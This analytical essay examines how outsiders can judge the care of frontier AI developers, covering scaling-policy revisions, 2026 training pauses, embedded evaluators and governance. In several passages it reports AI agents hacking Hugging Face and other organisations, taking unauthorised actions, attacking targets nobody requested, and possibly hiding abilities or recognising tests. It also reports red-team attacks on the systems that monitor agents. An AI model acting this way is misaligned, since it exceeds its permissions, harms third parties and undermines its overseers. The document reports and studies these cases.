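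In 2023 Anthropic had also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It dropped this promise in March 2025, saying that dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels. Two months later it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. When Obsolete asked about the missing definition, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. The company later added that it did have thresholds for ASL-4, though these lacked the detailed warning signs it had promised. Shortly before the release, Anthropic also decided that ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that the biological danger came from many people bypassing a model's safeguards, and that theft by a few employees would add little to it.

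Each of these changes has a plausible reason. But two came within a few months of the first model they applied to, when a company has the most to gain from a looser rule.

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic separated what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. It said of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". According to the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the responsible ones could no longer carry out safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

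Anthropic's reasoning applies the careful-developer argument to stopping. Any developer with the same opinion of its competitors could copy that reasoning into its own policy. Wasil's first worry, that every company would think itself the careful one, then becomes a reason for the second, that none would know when to pause.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He calls the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments." He also cites Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic does not meet the standards it recommends to everyone, at least while it is in the lead, its experiment in self-governance has largely failed. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic, and think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments on paper that the company won't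 follow.

Dawn (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer hold back potentially dangerous AI if rivals were close to matching it. This accurately describes what the company promises but not everything it did, since it was holding back Mythos in the same month that it withdrew the promise. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, and under the current text it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic can therefore still stop, but it would judge at the time whether to do so.

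### What Anthropic still promises about its rivals

The version in force since 8 July 2026 contains three commitments that depend on competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed |
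| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it is safe | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt for similar effort or cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The commitment for a clear leader is close to Karnofsky's strategy written as a rule, because Anthropic would use its lead for safety. The duty to delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so Anthropic could resume once a rival had nearly caught up, even if it still had no strong argument that its model was safe.

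None of the three situations covers a close competitor with weak safeguards, the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for the rewrite. In that case, the policy requires Anthropic to explain its decision, not to delay. If Anthropic thinks the industry's overall risk is high and wants to go ahead because its own models add little to that risk, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. When this reasoning plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the trust that elects some of the directors must approve. The trustees hold no shares, so the decision is partly an outside one, but they would be judging the same argument about rivals that persuaded the company's leaders.

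### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's scaling policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and during development as well for a model with "Critical" capability. OpenAI promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had worked out what safeguards would be good enough, which is a clearer promise to stop than Anthropic now makes.

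OpenAI's policy also allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. It therefore can't relax its safeguards merely because it fears what a rival might do. But the least careful company with a comparable model still sets the minimum, because OpenAI has to be only somewhat more protective than that company.

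Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties safeguards to "critical capability levels." In the February 2025 version, the company described some of these safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, because they would do little good if only one developer adopted them, and said its own adoption might depend on what others did. Anthropic took much the same position a year later.

The companies also set different thresholds for self-improving AI. Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, the danger is Critical if AI can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and this continues for several months. Anthropic's threshold is only a doubling of the pace. A company could therefore be well past Anthropic's threshold without reaching OpenAI's, and neither company could accuse the other of a breach for choosing a different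 threshold.

### Anthropic crosses its own threshold

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research crossed if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI causes a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. The second condition is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. If a year's improvements in computing and methods are normally equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale, doubling the rate would make that 81-fold, or two years of progress in one.

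Anthropic revised this definition twice in 2026 before applying it. In April it said that doubling researchers' productivity would not count unless overall progress also doubled. In July it excluded cases where AI research tools only offset a slowdown from other causes. Both changes seem to make the threshold harder to cross, though Anthropic calls the first a clarification and justifies the second on the fair grounds that steady overall progress may not be about to speed up sharply.

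On 5 November, METR reported its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold already seemed to have been crossed.

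Anthropic agreed within days. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on how fast its work was advancing overall and on the models it expected to build, not on the ones it already had. The day before, it had judged that its new Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both judgements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

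Anthropic's decision to declare the threshold crossed counts in its favour, because it could have avoided its own rule if it had kept revising the definition or waited for proof from a finished model. But crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its own plans at this point are to attempt ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical AI development, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports that an outside expert has reviewed. It also says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

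Anthropic would have a duty to delay only if it also had either clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor at that level could show its model was safe. In the second case, it would have to wait only while its own safeguards were weaker than theirs. Anthropic could hardly have said that it had no close competitor when OpenAI was claiming in September to have overtaken it. Strong evidence about every competitor's safeguards would also be hard to get, and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information it needs.

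### When developers stopped in 2026

The leading developers stopped several times in 2026, usually in response to something they had seen a model do. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its agents had hacked into Hugging Face. Nine days later Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

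| Date in 2026 | Decision | Stated reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic withholds Mythos | Too dangerous for the public, above all in cyberattacks | Probably much of a lead of several months, according to Amodei |
| Summer | Anthropic pauses training of unreleased models | Unauthorised actions by its models | Several weeks of training |
| 28 September | OpenAI halts the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | Sales of a finished model |
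| Announced 30 November | Anthropic moves pretraining of its next model from November to January or later | Better alignment and protection against theft | At least six weeks, and the work of more than 100 staff |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | Time to examine the model before it helps build the next | Two weeks without that model's help in capabilities research |

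Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos from the public is the clearest case of a company giving up something valuable. Amodei later wrote that the preview version had scrambled the world's cybersecurity, and that biological risks might soon follow. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. The decision was Anthropic's biggest sacrifice of the year, as far as outsiders can tell, and it concerned cyberattacks, for which the company's current scaling policy sets no threshold. The policy covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in important positions, and automated research.

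Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic's summer pause followed two incidents, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. OpenAI had already paused some of its training. These pauses are the best examples of in-the-moment judgement working under competition, because both companies stopped expensive training when each could see the other close behind. But they stopped after their systems had broken into other organisations' computers, and they started again within weeks.

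OpenAI made its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra before release, after its researchers raised concerns. This was earlier than was possible in the July incidents, but still after training. Delaying a training run is harder to justify inside a company than withholding a finished model, because the company already knows what is wrong with the finished model, while nobody has yet seen the faults of the untrained one.

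### The September plan

On 12 September Amodei wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had sacrificed themselves for the group and attacked targets nobody had asked them to. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the whole internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

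Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic to taking only the first step unilaterally. He wrote that some of the coordination in the second step was legally difficult and would need government support, since competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law.

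Infobae objected that Anthropic had promised to let others watch what it did, which is not the same as slowing down. It said Anthropic would keep training as fast as the race required, "now with witnesses", until its rivals and several governments agreed. The same article accepts Amodei's logic that a developer who slows down alone gives the advantage to those who don't.

The evaluators could still help companies stop. If each company could see that the others had slowed down, none would have to rely on its own low opinion of them. But that would require evaluators in every leading company, and a promise by each to slow down if the others do.

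Anthropic had already gone slightly beyond the plan by the time critics were debating it. It disclosed in its October prospectus that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month", and in November it added the 14-day wait. Neither step depended on what a competitor did. They show that Anthropic can slow down by a few weeks on its own, even though it argued in February that it could not promise to stop alone. Both steps are small, though, and forecasters expect the training delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

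### Who checks the delay?

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened. Outsiders had not seen the original November date and will not see training begin. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Amodei has promised to extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January. But he has published no standard that others could use to judge whether the work is good enough.

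Tech Trenches supplies a partial answer, the prospectus. A false statement to investors carries legal risk, so the delay probably did take place. The prospectus also shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay by 26 October, five weeks before the essay presented it to the public. The delay can be both the business risk described to investors and the evidence of responsibility described to everyone else.

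Anthropic is using the delay to reassign staff, including some senior technical leaders, and has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. If so, it differs from the summer's pauses and is the closest example on record of a developer stopping before something went wrong.

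The 14-day wait is harder to verify. Anthropic may use a new model for alignment, security and safety research from the first day, and the company decides which work counts as safety. The line between safety work and other work is often unclear, since a better way of training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge these cases. Tech Trenches replies that he doesn't say whether anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log of what the new model was doing.

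Critics also complain that Anthropic kept releasing products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% on the day Amodei announced the delay, though index funds also had to buy them that day. Tech Trenches concludes that Anthropic released the products that sell this quarter on schedule.

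Amodei could answer that he never promised otherwise. He defined pacing as taking enough time to make models safe, without halting training or technical progress. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards, and limited internal use of one while testing continued, so the charge that it delayed nothing for sale goes too far. But the critics are right that Anthropic has mostly avoided the immediate commercial losses that come from withholding a finished model. Mythos was an exception, because Anthropic lost part of its lead by withholding it while customers were waiting. Delaying a training run reduces revenue many months later, if at all.

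Amodei accepts the critics' strongest point. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and uses this to argue for a law. Until there is one, people have about as much reason to rely on the delay as they have to trust those who set it.

### What would make Anthropic stop?

In the November essay, Amodei argues that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he believes AI can be built safely. He adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is the most far-reaching promise about stopping that Anthropic's leaders have made recently, and it doesn't depend on what rivals do.

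Amodei doesn't describe what would change his mind. Mowshowitz couldn't find an explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic would notice if AI couldn't be built safely, or why it would then stop.

The wording makes the promise hard to trigger. A failure shows only that one model or training method was unsafe, and engineers can nearly always suggest a repair. It is much harder to show that no repair will ever work. After Meta's AI hacked another company in August, Meta blamed a misconfiguration. According to Infobae, Amodei attributed Anthropic's incidents partly to imperfect filtering of broken training environments. These explanations may be correct, but a company that can explain every incident this way will never conclude that safe AI is impossible.

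A calculation with invented numbers shows how much evidence it might take to change a developer's mind. Suppose a company's leader is 90% sure that AI can be built safely, and that a serious incident is twice as likely if it can't. One incident should lower that confidence to 82%, a second to 69%, a third to 53% and a fourth to 36%. So a leader who reasons perfectly would need four independent incidents to conclude that AI probably can't be built safely. Real incidents are seldom independent, because the same fault may cause several. And if the leader decides that an incident was just as likely either way, it won't change their confidence.

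Waiting for confidence to fall below half would in any case be reckless. Someone who is 69% sure that AI can be built safely still sees a 31% chance that it can't. Amodei's standard is presumably much stricter, but he gives no number. Infobae reports that one of Anthropic's safety leaders put the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10%. So people at the company can hold such a view while its models keep improving. This doesn't show that Anthropic has broken its promise, because the estimate may include the risk from other companies' systems.

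Anthropic's scaling policy sets a better test than Amodei's promise, which puts the burden of proof on the case for stopping. The policy requires a clear leader to have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained before continuing development. A leader without that argument would have to wait.

The company has already written down much of what such an argument would need. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies on several claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can conceal, and that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Researchers could find that any of these beliefs is false. If Anthropic found a model with strong hidden abilities, for example, it would lose one of its main reasons for thinking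 the model safe to use. It could say now, before it knows what researchers will find, which findings would make it stop and for how long.

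## How can an outsider tell whether a developer is careful?

An outsider learns most from a developer's willingness to make sacrifices that a careless company would be unwilling to make. Karnofsky conceded in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* that it is hard to get a reliable signal of a lab's intentions, though he thought the labs' relative reputations carried some information. But relative reputations only rank the labs, so the top one could still be far too careless.

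### What makes a signal informative?

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how a costly act can reveal something that talk can't. Suppose a company gains *B* from looking careful, perhaps through easier recruitment or friendlier regulators. A signal separates careful companies from careless ones if it costs a careful company less than *B* and a careless one more than *B*. If it costs both less than *B*, both will send it, and outsiders won't be able to tell them apart.

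Suppose, using invented numbers, that looking careful is worth $1 billion to an AI company, and that admitting outside evaluators costs any company $300 million in staff time and leaked secrets. A careless company also expects to lose $1.5 billion when the evaluators publish their findings. It refuses because admitting them would cost it $1.8 billion in total, while a careful company accepts because it would pay only $300 million.

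If the company can remove material before publication, so that only a share *q* of the damage remains, the careless company's cost falls to 0.3 + 1.5*q* billion dollars. This is less than $1 billion when *q* is below about 47%. Both companies then admit evaluators, and the outsider has to judge them by what the evaluators manage to publish.

The more often careless companies send a signal, the less it should change an outsider's mind. Suppose an outsider thinks a company has a 20% chance of being careful, and the company then does something that 90% of careful companies would do. If 60% of careless companies would also do it, the chance rises only to 27%. If 10% of careless companies would, it rises to 69%.

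| Signal | What it would cost a careless company | How the company could avoid the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Almost nothing | It has no need to |
| Published risk reports | Embarrassment, if they are candid | Write vaguely, or leave out the worst |
| Forgone revenue | Money, for a benefit it doesn't value | Choose sacrifices that also please regulators or investors |
| Binding governance | Control over its own decisions | Keep a way to change the rules |
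| Protection for staff who speak out | Exposure by people who know the facts | Send complaints through its own lawyers |
| Outside access | Exposure by people with no stake | Choose the evaluators, narrow their task, redact |

### Statements, reports and sacrifices

A developer's statements are the weakest evidence that it is careful. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes an open letter that, by August 2026, was calling for people to prepare for a possible slowdown in frontier AI development. Anyone could sign such a letter and keep developing AI at full speed, because it called only for preparation.

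Risk reports are better evidence of care, since a candid one is unpleasant to publish. Mowshowitz has found those from Anthropic and OpenAI, and sometimes Google, embarrassing for the companies, alarming, enlightening, or all three. But he can't see how a law could require reports that xAI or Meta would find hard to game, or that the other three couldn't game if they chose to. He notes that Anthropic already wrote one framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and keeps a separate scaling policy as its real one.

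Outsiders can sometimes check these reports. In May 2026 METR reviewed the part on AI that automates research in Anthropic's February risk report, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR later compared the August report with a private version and other unpublished data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

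Both problems made Anthropic's position look more comfortable than the evidence warranted, which counts against the company. But METR could find the second one only because Anthropic had shared the private version. An outsider who penalized Anthropic for the error without crediting it for the access would reward companies that share nothing.

A company can also publish a reassuring report in good faith and be wrong. OpenAI trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and it found out only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so even an honest earlier report would not have mentioned the message board.

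Forgone revenue is more persuasive evidence. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission, and its decision to withhold Mythos fits that description. A careless company would lose as much money as a careful one by making such a sacrifice, but would get nothing it values in return. It is hard, though, to work out what else the company gained. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances dictate its decision in ways outsiders can't easily see.

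### Can a company bind itself?

Governance should in principle be the best signal, because a company that gives someone else the power to overrule it can't reverse that decision when the pressure rises, but the only dramatic test so far went badly. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board used its full legal authority over the company to dismiss Sam Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board's legal authority could not keep the staff and computing power from going elsewhere.

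When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, though it owned only about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, directors must disregard shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions. A foundation committee can stop the release of a model.

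On its face, that power is stronger than anything a minority shareholder would normally have. But largely the same people sat on both boards when the new structure began, and a foundation can hardly restrain a company if its directors have already approved, in their other role, the decision they are supposed to review. The state officials are more independent. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI may defeat these allegations, but a lawsuit can force a company to produce documents it would never have published, as Musk's did.

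Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of its directors. When the company described the trust in 2023, the trust had five seats and was eventually to elect a majority of the board. Anthropic also allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

This exception matters more now that Anthropic is a listed company. A supermajority may be very hard to assemble if ordinary investors hold most of the votes, which would make the trust safer than it was. But if founders and a few large backers hold most of them, they could easily overrule the trustees. An outsider should therefore check who holds the votes and what majority they need before looking at the trustees' credentials.

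Outsiders would learn little from either Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's foundation until that body had overruled somebody. They would learn the most if it stopped something the chief executive badly wanted to do and the decision held. If the board and the executives always agree, the executives may be careful or the board may be weak.

### Samin's case against Anthropic

The AI safety campaigner Mikhail Samin argued in *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy* (2025) that Anthropic's good reputation is mostly undeserved. He accuses its leaders of misleading people about their intentions, moving steadily towards OpenAI's positions, and lobbying to weaken useful laws. He thinks many of the staff sincerely care about the danger, so the leaders have a strong reason to appear to care too, and nobody can tell what they would do when it mattered most. He wants employees to demand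 answers and a structure that would hold the leaders to their word.

One of his examples concerns New York's RAISE Act. In June 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the bill could impose multi-million-dollar fines for minor, technical violations and was a real risk to smaller companies. The bill's author replied that it covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on a final training run, and that courts normally keep the largest fines for severe violations. The bill's author was plainly right about small companies, and Clark's warning about them was misleading whether or not he meant it to be.

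But Clark also thought the bill defined a safety incident too loosely and that its 72-hour reporting deadline would produce a flood of unnecessary reports. A company can want regulation and still dislike a particular bill. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a few months later. Mowshowitz reports that in his November 2026 essay, Amodei opposed any broad federal ban on state AI laws and any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Those positions would expose Anthropic to more lawsuits and stricter rules, so they are hard to explain if its leaders only want to be left alone.

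Defenders also say that Anthropic's critics expect a company to behave like a campaign group. They say Anthropic has done valuable technical research and helped establish scaling policies, and that its lobbying, though sometimes wrong, isn't bad enough to show bad faith. This answers the charge that Anthropic is a fraud, but not Samin's point about governance, which doesn't depend on the leaders being dishonest. If the leaders are sincere today, they would lose little by accepting a structure that could overrule them, and it would protect the company's mission from their successors.

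### What were embedded evaluators promised?

In September 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". On 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work.

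Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that familiar evaluators controlled their own methods and conclusions. It kept the right to approve reports from newer evaluators. OpenAI said it only wanted confidential information removed and wasn't seeking to approve the full text. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have become more flexible.

A week later Anthropic announced its terms for METR, as described in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or Anthropic's own practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR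 may dispute in public without revealing the redacted content.

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, started on the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for its work, and *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, points out that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with significant commercial ties to a lab should do this job. Karnofsky anticipated the problem in 2023, when he listed choosing an overly "soft" auditor among the ways a company could get around a voluntary standard.

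METR is a more credible choice. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but the companies give it free access to their models. It would lose that access if it fell out with them, so it isn't fully independent either.

### What METR could tell the public

METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating began before the embedded programme and ran separately from it. It is the best example so far of an outsider seeing much that the public may never hear about. According to Mowshowitz's account of METR's report, METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

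METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, but most of the key evidence is missing from the public version because Anthropic could redact anything it liked. METR could say only how much access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its conclusions depended on them. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal.

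Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his full defence, which is that the details are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a good reason, and a careful company would probably make the same redactions, but a careless one would too, for the commercial reason alone, so they aren't evidence either way. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report, which would let officials read the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

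Despite the redactions, METR published a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic. Less than two months after Amodei called for a slowdown, and just before the company sold shares to the public, METR announced that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. In the terms of the invented example, much of the damaging information got through.

### OpenAI's narrower terms

OpenAI's evaluators are METR and three research organisations that study how AI models behave: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares their terms at OpenAI with METR's terms at Anthropic.

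| Evaluator | People and time | What they examine | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Most of what the company's own risk teams can see | Its findings, with narrow redactions it may dispute publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, without confidential material |
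| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| METR at OpenAI | Not specified | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Depends on agreed terms |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not specified | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

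The companies' documents support Mowshowitz's judgement that this falls well short of an employee's access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which each evaluator first agrees a scope with the company. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's task is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

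The rule on conversations may be the most restrictive. Apollo can't publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an employee said the company had skipped a test, for example, Apollo would need that confirmation or other evidence, such as a record, before it could tell the public. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which gives the company some reason not to refuse too often. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this freedom to describe its own limits essential to the agreement. OpenAI also can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

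Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the members of the evaluators' teams. It also says outsiders had little time after the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site in all, after an initial visit of two days. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

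Supporters of the pilot can fairly reply that no law required it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes staff working inside OpenAI on whether its tests catch deception and manipulation, a question the public badly needs answered. Transluce and OpenAI also plan about eight weeks of broader work in early 2027. If that work happens on better terms, the pilot will look like the first step OpenAI says it is, but if the terms stay the same, Altman's promise of "employee-like access" was an exaggeration.

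### The OpenAI dismissals

On 9 October 2026, during these negotiations, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or to speaking out.

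The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to Boise State Public Radio, Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

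Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job is to brief an evaluator can still share something they shouldn't. Outsiders can't tell without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Even if the firing was justified, employees who saw the company's liaison lose a job over contact with an evaluator will be more careful about what they tell the next evaluator. Mowshowitz makes the same point.

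Balesni says that in the week of the dismissal, auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. Balesni asked colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already publicly promised access, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak now thinks the promise was "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to withdraw quietly. Both have reason to be bitter, but the terms OpenAI published a month later are consistent with what they say.

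### Can staff speak out?

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. This followed a public row over agreements that seemed to require staff to get permission before taking concerns to regulators, though OpenAI insisted it had never tried to stop them. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* finds that the policy offers few specific protections. Complaints go through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. Most employees can be dismissed at will and could lose valuable future payouts.

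Anthropic had a similar problem in 2024, when it acknowledged that some departing employees had signed agreements not to criticise it and said it wouldn't enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. It was preparing to publish its own whistleblowing policy in December 2025. A company gives up little by publishing a policy until somebody uses it, so an outsider would learn more from seeing one employee embarrass the company and keep their job and shares.

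Some staff have talked without waiting for protection. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies reportedly have models far more powerful than their public ones, and have struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

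This testimony deserves more weight than praise from the same people would, because employees with shares gain nothing financially by saying that the next product is too dangerous to sell. However, the report gives no count of these employees, and unnamed sources may be unusually worried or talkative. The report is evidence against either company being careful enough, but it describes much the same fears at both, so it barely helps an outsider choose between them.

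### What do the ratings add?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes the *AI Safety Index*, which grades the main developers. A panel of independent experts uses public documents and the companies' survey answers to mark each company in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very powerful AI. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) each got a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

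The gap between the top three and the rest is large enough to be meaningful. The order within the top three is much less certain, because a small change in the weights could alter it. The grades also predate the hacking incidents, the withheld models and the rewritten scaling policy of 2026.

A more fundamental limit is that the panel can grade only what it can see. A company that publishes a candid framework gets a better grade than one that takes the same precautions in private, and a company that publishes an impressive framework and ignores it may get a better grade than either. Readers therefore have to infer how careful a company is from how open it is. The index is still useful because disclosure gives outsiders more chances to catch a company being careless, and careless companies would rather avoid that.

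### Which differences are well evidenced?

The clearest difference between developers is how much they let outsiders check their work. METR's list of its publications from October 2025 to November 2026 includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, three pieces of work on OpenAI's models or safeguards (not counting the Hugging Face investigation), and no review of a particular model or report from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. METR does name Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. Other evaluators, including government institutes, also test models, so the list understates how much outside checking some companies allow.

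The terms published by the companies and evaluators also show that Anthropic has given METR broader access than OpenAI has given any of its evaluators. The difference is greatest in the right to publish and in contact with staff. It is smaller between OpenAI's pilot and the terms Anthropic gives SecureBio.

There is much less evidence that Anthropic's systems are under better control. A METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI in the autumn, with a similar result. Agents from both companies have broken into other organisations' computers. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents caused more alarm, but there have been too few incidents to tell which company has the lower underlying risk.

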